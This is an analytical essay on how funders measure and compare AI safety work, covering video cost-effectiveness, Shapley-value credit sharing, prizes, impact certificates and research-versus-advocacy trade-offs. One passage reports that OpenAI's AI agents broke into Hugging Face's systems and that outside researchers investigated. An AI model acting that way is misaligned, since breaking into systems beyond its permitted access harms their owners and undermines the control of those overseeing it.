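Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. AI Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their videos, were among the best. Rational Animations, which had spent more than $4 million, came eighth, and Doom Debates was third from the bottom. By comparison, Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a dollar spent on YouTube advertising buys about eight unadjusted minutes.

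They gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and Rational Animations' a weight of 4, mainly because all of the roughly 50 people they asked named Miles first as a maker of AI safety videos. Three also said they worked in the field because of him. But Abramovitch found nearly all of the 50 over three days at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and at a social gathering called Taco Tuesday, and he acknowledged a bias towards San Francisco and AI safety circles. Michaël Trazzi, another video maker, objected that people may think of Miles first just because he started earliest. Trazzi's own YouTube channel had received an overall quality weight of 0.2, one-sixtieth of Miles's.

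Some of the data was also wrong. In the discussion after the study, Trazzi reported about ten times as many viewing minutes for his TikTok clips as it had used. Miles calculated that the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. The study estimated his costs at $1 million, while he put his total funding at about $300,000, though the $1 million was meant to include unpaid work. The study also left out his appearances on Computerphile, a popular channel run by other people. Those appearances account for most of his viewing time, but Computerphile's makers also contributed to them.

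Another reader ranked the channels by views per dollar instead of minutes. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, and the next channel had 36, while Rational Animations got 5 and Doom Debates 1. Counting views gives the same weight to someone who scrolls past after a few seconds as to someone who watches for half an hour. Counting minutes gives too much weight to long viewing, because a viewer probably learns less from the hundredth minute than from the first. A funder's choice of measure can therefore change which channels look worth funding.

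### From watching to acting

Neither measure shows whether viewers did anything afterwards. Trazzi gave the example of a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their representatives about AI. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had about 18 times as many views but produced fewer emails. The comparison suggests that a funder who wants emails should count them directly, but it doesn't show which channel is more persuasive in general, because the Siliconversations video was entirely about sending emails.

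The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about threats to humanity's survival, measured whether its media work changed people's views, a step between seeing the work and acting on it. It surveyed people who had seen the work and found that an average of 22% lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is such a threat. It estimated that it had persuaded about 1.8 million people in total. But its audience estimates relied mostly on circulation figures, which its founder thought might be too high, and many people who receive a newspaper don't read every article in it.

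80,000 Hours has published unusually detailed figures for its videos. The first, about a scenario called AI 2027, cost about $160,000 including staff time, and people watched it for 1.4 million hours, which works out to $0.11 per hour. The next cost $174,000 and was watched for 419,000 hours, or $0.39 per hour. Each hour of viewing cost more than three times as much, even though the same team made both videos and had more experience by the second. The first video's subject seems to have been especially popular, since other channels also did well with it.

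80,000 Hours guessed that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. That hundredfold range is far wider than the difference in cost between the two videos. The organisation acknowledged it had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed viewers' behaviour. It could learn more by asking people who apply for its career advice how they first heard of it, then following up on what they do. That would still miss anyone influenced by a video who never contacted 80,000 Hours.

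Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* used an average of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to argue for paying 20 new creators for three months. Chen had an interest in such a programme. In his introduction to the study on Manifund's website, he wrote that Manifund had funded popular AI safety videos and might run a creator fellowship at Mox. The average comes mostly from established channels and largely leaves out creators who gave up early, so new creators will probably do worse at first. One very successful creator could still raise the programme's average above 120.

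### Shared software and new organisations

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for testing AI models, can help other researchers without the institute hiring staff for each new user. Downloads are easy to count but measure adoption poorly, because one team's automated systems may download the same package many times. Published tests that used Inspect and improvements contributed by outside programmers are better evidence.

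The counterfactual is whatever those teams would have used instead. Suppose 50 teams adopt a testing tool, and 30 of them would otherwise have used another free one that was just as good. If the remaining 20 would each have spent three months writing their own, the tool saved five years of work. The institute could estimate this fairly cheaply by surveying users, then subtract the time its own staff spent maintaining the tool. Researchers who run the same tests can also check each other's results more easily, a benefit not counted in the time saved.

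Organisations founded by former staff are easy to find, because founders usually list their earlier employers. But simply counting them can mislead. On CEA's scale, for example, a new project earned 50 points whether it later became a research institute or closed within months. An evaluator should wait long enough to see which projects survive, and include the failures.

Even a lasting success may owe little to the founders' former employer. Suppose two researchers leave a laboratory and start an institute that employs 40 researchers. If they would have started it only a year later without their time at the laboratory, and value is discounted by 20% a year, the laboratory can claim a fifth of the institute's value, equivalent to eight researchers. The evaluator should then subtract the work the two founders would have done had they stayed, and allow for any of the 40 who left other safety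 jobs to join. The evaluator should also divide the number of new organisations by the number of former employees, because a large laboratory will produce more founders than a small one even if working there makes nobody more likely to start an organisation.

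## Who gets the credit when several groups contributed?

A grantmaker pays a graduate's living costs, a training programme teaches her, and a research institute hires her. All three then count her as one new AI safety researcher in their annual reports. A donor who adds up these accurate reports will count three new researchers instead of one.

The same overlap can make a loss look like a good return. Suppose her first year of research is worth $200,000 to the donor, and each organisation spent $100,000 on her. If she needed all three, each can report $2 of value for every dollar it spent, even though together they spent $300,000 to get research worth $200,000.

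Double counting shrinks when no contributor was indispensable. If the researcher had a 60% chance of doing the same work without the grant, 70% without the course and 80% without that employer, the three organisations raised her chances by 40, 30 and 20 percentage points. Those effects add up to 90% of a researcher, so the donor can't correct the total simply by dividing it by three.

### Two groups and one result

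Credit is also hard to divide when advocacy groups share a victory. For example, two groups might campaign for an accident reporting clause that a funder values at 100. Passing the clause may require both campaigns, or either one may be enough.

| | Both groups needed | Either group enough |
|---|---|---|
| Value if only one group campaigns | 0 | 100 |
| Value if both campaign | 100 | 100 |
| Counterfactual impact of each group | 100 | 0 |
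| Sum of the two counterfactual impacts | 200 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each group | 50 | 50 |

If the clause passes only when both groups work on it, removing either group loses the full value of 100, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100. If either group's work is enough, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the clause passed because of their work.

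*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* discusses four organisations that were all necessary for one benefit. It argues that there is no paradox if their separate impact figures don't add up to their joint figure. Each separate figure is measured against a world without that organisation, while the joint figure is measured against a world without any of them. That is correct, but it doesn't help a funder decide how to share a $100,000 reward between the groups.

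The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, always divides the whole result among the contributors. Each contributor's share is the amount the result grows when they join, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined. With two groups, if both are needed, the second to join adds 100, and if either is enough, the first to join adds 100. In both cases, each group adds 100 in one of the two possible orders and nothing in the other, so its share is 50.

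In symbols, the Shapley value of contributor i is:

φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of contributors, S is any set of them that leaves out i (including the empty set), |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the value its members would produce by themselves. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, down to 1, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the value i adds by joining them.

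### An employer and two applicants

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example in which the contributors have different roles. An organisation has one post, and whoever fills it will produce work worth 100. Two equally good applicants want it, and neither has anything else useful to do. The organisation and the two applicants can join in six possible orders.

| Order of joining | Employer adds | Applicant A adds | Applicant B adds |
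|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Employer, B, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, employer, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, employer, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, employer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, employer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The formula gives the employer the same result. The empty set has a weight of 1/3, but the employer adds nothing to it. The employer adds 100 to applicant A alone, to applicant B alone and to both together, with weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Those three terms add up to 66.7.

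With three applicants, the employer's share rises to 75 and each applicant's falls to 8.3. Sempere infers that much of a job's impact belongs to whoever created the job. This fits the view that AI safety needs founders more than it needs additional researchers, but the inference depends on the applicants being equally good and otherwise idle. The method would also be a strange way to hand out rewards, because it gives the applicants who didn't get the job the same credit as the one who did the work.

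### The argument for Shapley values

Sempere's main complaint about counterfactual impact is that people who try to maximise it can achieve less together. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund a $2,000 project together that produces 15 units of impact, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. If they share the large project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because it needs both donations. Each would therefore prefer the shared project, but together they would achieve 15 instead of 20. By Shapley values, each would get 7.5 for the shared project and 10 for a separate one, so both would choose the separate projects.

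Counterfactuals can also hide harm. In another example, ten people each copy an AI model and release it, and the first release does all the damage, valued at −10 million. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other nine would have released the model anyway. The Shapley value assigns each person −1 million.

A third example matters for no-growth strategies, which often aim to redirect other people's money. The Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as useful. The charity's counterfactual impact is $1.2 million and the Gates Foundation's is $400,000, which add up to $200,000 more than the $1.4 million of nets. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000, so they share the credit for the added money. If the Gates Foundation's alternative had been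 just as good as nets, the charity would get no credit beyond its own $1 million.

### Objections

A person making a single decision still needs to know what will change if she acts. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the shared project. Alice's money can now complete it and produce a value of 15, or go to a separate project and produce a value of 10. If she compares the Shapley values of 7.5 and 10, she will choose the separate project and waste Bob's donation.

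Sempere's method can avoid this mistake if Alice treats Bob's payment as fixed. She is then the only contributor left, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact. But Sempere also warns against treating other contributors as background, because Alice could wait for Bob to pay so that she can claim the whole 15. That would do no harm once, but if they give every year, Bob will learn to wait too, and the project may never get its first $1,000.

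Shapley values can also encourage duplication. Suppose two projects cost $1,000 each, one is worth 30 and the other 10, and a second donation to either achieves nothing. If Alice and Bob both fund the better project, each has a Shapley value of 15. If Alice switches to the other project, her Shapley value falls to 10, although the total rises from 30 to 40. Her counterfactual impact rises from 0 to 10, so maximising that simpler measure would lead her to the better choice. Sempere's informal proof that people who maximise Shapley value per dollar will also maximise the total doesn't hold in this case.

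The credit each group gets also depends on how the contributors are counted. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders that lead to another 500,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each, even though nobody has done anything differently. The charity remains cheaper per vaccination than the government under either count, but the choice of count could easily reverse a closer comparison.

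The credit an advocacy group gets for a law also depends on how the evaluator lists the contributors. If the group and the legislature were both necessary, each gets half the credit. If the evaluator counts the two chambers and the governor separately, the group gets a quarter. An evaluator could favour the group by choosing the shorter list, so a funder should settle the list before seeing any results and use the same one for every group it compares.

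Finally, the evaluator has to estimate what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved. Three contributors can form seven combinations, ten can form 1,023, and twenty can form more than a million. Only one of these happens, so the outcomes of the rest are guesses. If the evaluator decides that group A could have won a clause worth 40 without group B, instead of nothing, A's share of the 100 rises from 50 to 70. Sempere built a calculator that does the arithmetic, but the evaluator still has to supply the guesses.

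### Choosing a grant and rewarding past work

Much of this disagreement goes away once funders separate choosing the next grant from assigning credit afterwards. To choose a grant, a funder needs to know what it will change, given what everyone else is likely to do, and how much other money it will merely displace. If one group is certain to win the clause alone, funding a second group to pursue it achieves nothing, even if the second group would later deserve some of the credit.

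To reward work already done, a funder needs shares that add up to the whole prize. If a $100,000 prize were based on counterfactual impact, the funder would owe the two groups $200,000 in total if both had been necessary, and nothing if either would have been enough alone. With Shapley values, each group would receive $50,000 in both cases. An equal split would give the same result with far less effort, so calculating Shapley values is worthwhile only if the contributors had clearly unequal roles.

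Funders who coordinate fall between these cases, because each one's best choice depends on decisions the others have not yet made. If Alice and Bob can talk, they don't need Shapley values, because they can compare the two plans as though they were one donor with $2,000 and pick the plan worth 20. A rule for sharing credit becomes useful when they can't agree easily, perhaps because they value the projects differently or each wants the other to pay.

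When two funders like the same organisation, each may be tempted to wait for the other to pay, believing that the other will step in and that its own grant would change nothing. The organisation may then get money from neither. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who had evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, tells donors in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* not to think only about what one more dollar can do. He describes donors who insist on being the "funder of last resort" as defecting, which in game theory means taking advantage of other people's co-operation.

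He also thinks such donors reward bad behaviour. For example, an organisation might have $1 million and two projects that cost $1 million each, one worth 100 and the other 20. If it pays for the better project itself, a donor's $1 million will add only 20. If it spends its own money on the weaker project first, the donor's $1 million will fund the better one and add 100. Both projects get done either way, but a donor who looks only at the margin will prefer the organisation that put its best project at risk.

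Zvi still uses counterfactual reasoning in the same post, where he advises people to fund work that only they know about, partly because nobody else is likely to pay for it. Someone who gives $500 once can mostly ignore his advice on margins. It makes most sense for large donors who give repeatedly, because organisations and other funders will adapt to how those donors behave.

Conditional pledges are a practical way to stop funders from waiting for each other. When Lightcone Commons launched, Jaan Tallinn offered it $10 million on condition that other funders gave $10 million, according to Manifund. The tentative list showed a little over $14 million from the other funders, including about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Without him, the total was about $9.3 million, just under the threshold, though two anonymous donors had promised only minimum amounts and might have given more. Moskovitz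 could therefore claim that his $5 million had brought in Tallinn's $10 million, while Tallinn could claim credit for the money his offer had attracted. How much either man added depends on where the money would have gone otherwise, and much of it might have gone to AI safety through another fund.

### Prizes and impact certificates

Funders can also wait until the work is finished and pay for results. Announcing a retrospective prize gives people a reason to do good work without applying for a grant, and judges can look at what someone achieved instead of guessing from a proposal. But researchers need an income while they work, and many can't afford to spend a year on something that may win nothing.

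Impact certificates are meant to solve that problem by letting investors pay first. A certificate is a share in any prize that a project later wins. In an example from *Manifund x AI Worldviews*, Alice sells Bob 20% of an essay's future winnings for $1,000, and the essay wins $25,000. Bob receives $5,000, a profit of $4,000, and Alice keeps $20,000 plus the $1,000 he paid her. If the essay had won nothing, Alice would still have kept Bob's $1,000.

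An AI safety trial in 2023 used the $225,000 in prizes that Coefficient Giving had offered for essays on when AI might match human abilities and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe. Manifund's *AI Worldviews* explains that authors could sell shares of their potential winnings to wealthy investors. Manifund's *YC W24 Application* (2023) later acknowledged that this round was not an official partnership and "didn't get much engagement". Since the prizes would have existed without the certificates, the trial provides almost no evidence about whether certificates lead to better research.

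In a trial with forecasting projects, sponsors promised at least $20,000 and investors funded 18 projects. *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* reports that some projects collapsed and their investors lost their whole investment, while others became worth far more than investors had predicted. Five judges valued each project, and the sponsors offered to buy the certificates at the median valuation. Reviewing its first year, Manifund (2024) judged that certificates worked as intended but did not yet have a real market. *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* describes a later round in which investors could only give their winnings to charity, which removed the ordinary profit motive.

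AI Safety GiveWiki, formerly called AI Safety Impact Markets, used retrospective evaluations to guide new donations. According to *Regrant up to $600,000 to AI safety projects with GiveWiki*, about 50 donors with a combined budget of $614,401 wanted to use its rankings. A user who registered donations there would probably redirect less than 10% of that budget, or about $61,000. The evaluations affected the rankings only indirectly, because a project's score depended on the donations it had received. *The top AI safety bets for 2023* describes the scores as "two hops removed" from the evaluations.

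The Corrigibility Research Fund, a more recent attempt, supports research on corrigibility, which means designing AI systems that help people stay in control and correct them. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) describes a plan to spend at least $200,000 that year, roughly half on grants and half on prizes. By November the fund had paid $75,000 in prizes, with $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September. It had also given $132,000 in grants to eight of more than 100 applicants, according to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*. The fund's manager, Max Harms, hopes grants will get projects started and prizes will support them once they have proved their quality. He also encourages researchers to find investors under something like the certificate model.

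Harms believes that prizes sometimes buy more research per dollar than grants, because many people may work on a problem in the hope of winning. The funder pays less partly because entrants who don't win work for free, so a fair comparison has to include their time. A prize also can't have caused work that someone finished before hearing of it. It can only affect what they and others do next, which depends on whether they expect more prizes, and the fund has promised none beyond 2026.

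The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering much more money, a prize of $5 million to $20 million, for starting inspections in which leading AI companies help check one another's security under independent supervision. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million and will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. If two companies and a supervisor are all indispensable to the first inspection, each could claim to have caused it. The fund will have to divide the prize among them, and perhaps also among any advocates who persuaded the companies to take part.

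Prizes can encourage investors to back projects that are harmful in expectation, a risk that grants can avoid. A project with an even chance of doing 100 units of good or 150 units of harm has an expected value of −25, but its investors would share a prize if it went well and lose only their stake if it went badly. The funder could refuse to reward projects that looked reckless at the start, however well they turned out, but this would deter investors only if they believed in advance that the funder would keep to the rule.

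### How credit-seeking can damage coalitions

Groups that need credit to raise money have a reason to work alone. Say a joint letter from two groups to a legislator is worth 100, and a letter from one group is worth 60. If a funder gives each group half the credit for joint work, each gets 50, so either could get 60 by writing first without the other. The same incentive can lead a group to keep a useful contact to itself, or to insist on announcing a success that a legislator would rather present as her own.

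Giving every member full credit removes that temptation but creates another. In one of Sempere's examples, twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or work alone and each do something worth 10. With full credit, everyone joins the shared project, because each person is then credited with 100 instead of 10. Together they produce 100, but they would have produced 200 by working separately.

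*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* likewise argues that careless counterfactual reasoning can lead people to overcount or undercount their contributions and so choose worse actions. These arguments concern incentives and include no data on how often groups behave this way. Many advocates care more about the law than about who gets credit for it. But the risk probably grows when groups compete for the same few funders, as they do in AI safety.

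A funder that supports several members of a coalition can first judge them together, by comparing the result with their total spending. That avoids counting the same result twice, and no member gains by taking credit from another. The funder must still decide which members to keep supporting. It can ask each one in confidence whose help mattered most, because a group has less reason to exaggerate a partner's work than its own. Partners might agree to praise each other, so the funder should ask for details, such as who drafted the text or arranged the meeting, and check them against emails and drafts.

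## Can growth and its alternatives be compared on one scale?

Rules for sharing credit don't settle whether a funder should pay for researchers or for a campaign. The funder can roughly count the years of work that hired researchers produce, but nobody can observe the small change a campaign makes to a law's chance of passing. To put both on one scale, the funder has to decide how many years of research the law would be worth.

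### A break-even calculation

A funder has $2 million, enough to add ten researchers to the field for a year at $200,000 each. The same money would pay for a campaign that raises a safety law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points. The campaign is the better choice if 2% of the law's value is more than 10 researcher-years, so the law must be worth more than:

10 / 0.02 = 500 researcher-years

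The field had about 600 technical staff in 2025, so 500 researcher-years is about ten months of its technical work. A funder may find it easier to judge whether a law is worth that much research than to put a dollar value on the law. The comparison also doesn't depend on the size of the possible disaster, because a worse disaster makes both research and laws more valuable.

The campaign's 2-point effect is the least reliable number. The next table shows how valuable the law would have to be, in researcher-years, if the true effect were anywhere from 0.2 to 5 points and $2 million bought between 7 and 14 researcher-years.

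| True rise in the law's chance of passing | If $2 million buys 7 researcher-years | If it buys 10 | If it buys 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 3,500 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 2 points | 350 | 500 | 700 |
| 5 points | 140 | 200 | 280 |

The threshold changes by a factor of two across each row and by a factor of 25 down each column. A funder who learned from a perfect study of researchers' careers that $2 million buys exactly 10 researcher-years would still not know whether the law has to be worth 200 researcher-years or 5,000. Learning the campaign's exact effect would help far more. But by the sample-size formula used for training programmes, reliably distinguishing a 22% success rate from a 20% one would take about 6,500 campaigns in each group.

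Better career data would still help a funder choose between two training programmes, but it would not settle which research matters. Different answers to that question could change the Center for AI Safety's scores a thousandfold.

### Why track records mislead

A funder who judges a campaign group by its past results can misjudge its value. If each campaign has a 5% chance of winning a law that would not otherwise pass, a group that runs 20 campaigns can expect one win on average. But there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that all 20 fail, and a 26% chance that the group wins two or more, which would make it look at least twice as good as it is.

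Twenty losses don't clearly identify a weak group either. A group with only a 1% chance per campaign would lose all 20 about 82% of the time. If a funder initially thought the two success rates equally likely, 20 losses would make them only about 70% sure that the group was the weaker kind. The better group would have to run 59 campaigns before its chance of losing them all fell below 5%.

The better group could still be an excellent investment. At the earlier price, its 20 campaigns cost as much as 200 researcher-years. If the law is worth 1,000 researcher-years, the expected return is five times the cost, although the funder has a 36% chance of getting nothing. A funder who judged the group by its record would often close it before it won.

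A group that will never win anything can always use the same calculation to claim that it has been unlucky. The funder needs evidence besides wins and losses, such as whether legislators used the group's text.

### The chance of doing harm

A campaign can also do harm, for example by turning one political party against AI safety. If the $2 million campaign adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a backlash, and the backlash would do half as much harm as the law would do good, the campaign's expected value falls from 2% to 1.5% of the law's value. The law then has to be worth about 670 researcher-years instead of 500. If the backlash would do twice as much harm as the law would do good, the expected harm cancels the expected benefit, and no law is valuable enough to justify the campaign.

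Research also carries a risk, because some of it helps companies build more powerful systems. If one of the ten researchers does such work, and a year of it undoes three years of safety research, the $2 million buys a net 9 − 3 = 6 researcher-years. The campaign is then the better use of the money if the law is worth more than 300 researcher-years.

Nobody has good estimates of either risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a violent attack in 2026, which AI safety groups condemned, may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition. One attack can't establish that, but it is a reason to ask campaigners how they expect frightened people to respond. According to Manifund, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process has said it does not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably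 inflame public debate about AI.

### Research or advocacy?

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts from 2025, he argued that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that this ratio was backwards. He had a direct interest in the question. In the first post, *Please Donate to CAIP*, he said that traditional donors had declined to keep funding his organisation and that it would have to close without new money within 30 days.

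He counted about 202 full-time governance researchers in the United States and 56 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He left out technical researchers and his own ten staff, whom he expected to have to leave the field. If all ten were advocates, including them would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to 1. He did not publish the list, so outsiders can't easily check the count, which predates the large election campaigns of 2026.

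His main argument is that AI companies gain more from releasing systems early than they lose if something goes wrong, and that someone has to change those incentives through politics. Governance research helps mostly by making advocates more effective, so it is worth little if there are few advocates to use it. A simple model shows what this argument depends on:

V = Aᵃ × Rᵇ

V is the total impact, A the number of advocates and R the number of researchers, while a and b reflect how strongly impact depends on each group. In this model, one more advocate adds (a/b) × (R/A) times as much impact as one more researcher. R/A is 3.6 by Green-Lowe's count, so an extra advocate is 3.6 times as valuable if both groups matter equally. If research matters 3.6 times as much, the two are worth the same and the existing ratio is already right. The count therefore supports hiring advocates only if research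 matters less than 3.6 times as much as advocacy, which can't be determined from a headcount.

Some people would rather wait until researchers know which policies work and advocates are more skilled. Green-Lowe replied that people learn advocacy mainly by doing it, and that waiting would not avoid opposition. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, some of whom would notice any serious AI bill. That is a good reason not to count on surprise, but campaigns can still affect how much opposition there is, as Leading the Future's attack on Alex Bores illustrates.

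Green-Lowe also calculated that a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion, valuing each life at $1 million. His organisation's proposed rules would cost the industry about $1 billion a year. This comparison is a strong argument for the rules if the 0.1% is right, but a weak one for moving money from research to lobbying, because research with the same chance of preventing those deaths would also be worth $1 trillion.

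A 2026 appeal to individual donors made a narrower argument, based on US tax law. Charities registered under section 501(c)(3) can do only limited lobbying and can't take part in election campaigns, but donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Groups registered under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, but gifts to them aren't deductible. Many foundations avoid these groups, so the appeal urged individuals to fund them.

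The appeal includes an estimate of what such a switch would cost. A donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity can deduct all but the first $25,000, which saves about $341,000 in federal tax at a 35% rate. The gift therefore costs the donor about $659,000, the same as giving that amount to a lobbying group. For the switch to be worthwhile, each dollar given to the lobbying group would have to do at least 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity. For a donor who earns $3 million and gives $15,000, the required ratio is 1 because the gift is too small to deduct.

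As evidence that lobbying is neglected, the appeal compared the AI industry's spending on federal lobbying in 2025, more than $100 million, with the $310,000 spent by the largest AI safety lobbying group. This compares a whole industry with one organisation, and companies also lobby about copyright and electricity. The appeal also counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, but that count came from a search for the word "policy", and a reader named five more large policy grants. Another reader objected that the important distinction is between research and advocacy, since several charities that campaign on AI are short of money too.

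Other donors have gone further. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) calls policy and advocacy "much more neglected than technical research". In the discussion of *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, an adviser to donors judged gifts to some politicians and political action committees five times as impactful as gifts to the best lobbying groups, but gave no calculation there. An area may be neglected because its best opportunities are still open, or because earlier funders looked and found few. The mixed election results of 2026 don't settle which is true.

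People who want to expand research and grantmaking point to good projects that still lack money. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round, Zvi struggled to find worthy applicants, but by 2025 he saw more high-quality applications than the fund could support. Opponents also can't cancel out this expansion by spending more, as they can in a campaign, and a researcher hired today can keep working after a bill fails. Coefficient wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that its early support for the programme that became MATS had a surprisingly large return, and that some of its largest regrets were not funding neglected areas sooner. Those regrets could equally support funding advocacy, if that is what funders now neglect.

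Some people favour a mix. Zvi sees the highest value in groups that improve the policies of governments and AI companies, and in unconventional technical research. In 2025 he gave low priority to training programmes because he expected other funders to support them. But he acknowledged that the new wealth of OpenAI and Anthropic employees made a larger pool of projects more attractive. His choice depended partly on what other funders were doing, so a donor who shared his views could still give differently.

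### How each strategy affects the other

Research can give advocates evidence and credibility. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked two outside organisations, including Redwood Research, to investigate. According to TNW, Redwood's chief scientist worked on OpenAI's premises for six days with two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems. A lobbying group without technical staff could not have done this investigation.

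The incident also made advocacy easier. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes Nate Soares, who warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, about a visit to Washington that autumn. He had arranged to meet one representative, but about six members of Congress came by with urgent questions. A campaign that usually adds 2 points might add much more in such a month, but only if a group already has people ready to answer. The break-even threshold can therefore change quickly for reasons unrelated to the group's spending.

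Laws can also make research more valuable. If companies voluntarily adopt half of all useful safety research, and a law would make them adopt the rest, the law would double the value of every researcher's work. The law would be worth an extra 600 researcher-years each year with 600 researchers, and an extra 1,200 with 1,200 researchers. In this example, growth in research strengthens the argument for advocacy.

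But growth can also limit advocacy, because a research organisation that relies on foundations will usually grow as a charity, subject to the lobbying limits. It can avoid these limits by setting up a separate lobbying group, as the Center for AI Safety has done, but that group then has to find donors who can give to it. Some large funders can; for example, Coefficient gave $3 million in 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) group.

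Relying on one large funder creates another limit. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. *An update from Good Ventures* reports that the foundation decided to leave several areas that together made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. Even a cut that small for the foundation could remove most of a grantee's income. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote in early 2025 that many AI safety organisations got about 80% of their budgets from this one source. If it stopped funding them, their other donors would have to give five times as much to make up the difference. Todd added that the foundation had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, which may be the groups best able to persuade Republican legislators.

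One answer is to find more donors. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, pools money from "well over a dozen donors" and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. Another is to have more people judge the grants, as Lightcone Commons does with 15 evaluators. This protects groups less from losing a donor than from one evaluator's mistakes, because Moskovitz is also one of the platform's main funders.

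The money expected from Anthropic would reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna, but much of it would come from people who have worked at the same company and may think alike. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one effective altruism conference, more than twice as many as from four rival companies combined. Critics worry that such donors will prefer technical research to campaigns that would slow Anthropic down. Anthropic gives money to Public First Action, but it supports some of the rules that group campaigns for, so a better test would be whether its employees fund groups that oppose the company.

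Some of the money comes with restrictions. Anthropic has ruled out using its Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new 'public good' fund*. This makes it harder to use the fund to buy political influence, and it means that if the fund supports AI safety, it will expand research and other charitable work but not lobbying. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported in October that AI companies had not yet decided who would choose the recipients of their giving or how transparent they would be.

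Moskovitz and Tuna also have a financial link to Anthropic, in which Moskovitz invested in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the stake at about $500 million and reported that the couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna said they wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest" and put any large return back into philanthropy. The couple no longer stand to profit personally, but their philanthropy still gains if Anthropic's value rises.

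Coefficient went further with a policy it announced on 22 October 2026. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and may receive shares in return. By default, it will now give those shares immediately to a malaria charity, so that neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the aim is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent". According to Manifund, Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

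The policy removes a conflict of interest, since Coefficient could otherwise profit from rules that favoured companies it had invested in. But it allows exceptions and covers only new investments, so it doesn't deal with the older Anthropic stake. It also can't stop future donors with Anthropic shares from influencing what Coefficient funds. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor, TNW's source, that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Outsiders could check that claim if Coefficient published how much it receives from AI company shareholders and what it declines to fund.

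### Working without a single score

A funder can still use a break-even threshold without knowing the law's exact value. If it is confident that a law is worth at least 8,000 researcher-years, the campaign is the better choice in every case in the earlier table. If it thinks the law is worth less than 100, the researchers are always the better choice. Between those values, the funder should write down which assumption decided its choice, so that critics can challenge it.

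A funder can make a risky campaign cheaper by setting milestones in advance and stopping if one is missed. The $2 million campaign might have three equally expensive stages: finding a legislator to introduce the bill, winning a committee vote, and winning the final vote. If the chances of passing the first two stages are 40% and 50%, the funder will pay for the second stage 40% of the time and the third 20% of the time. This lowers the expected cost from $2 million to about $1.07 million. The campaign still raises the law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points, so the law has to be worth only about 270 researcher-years.

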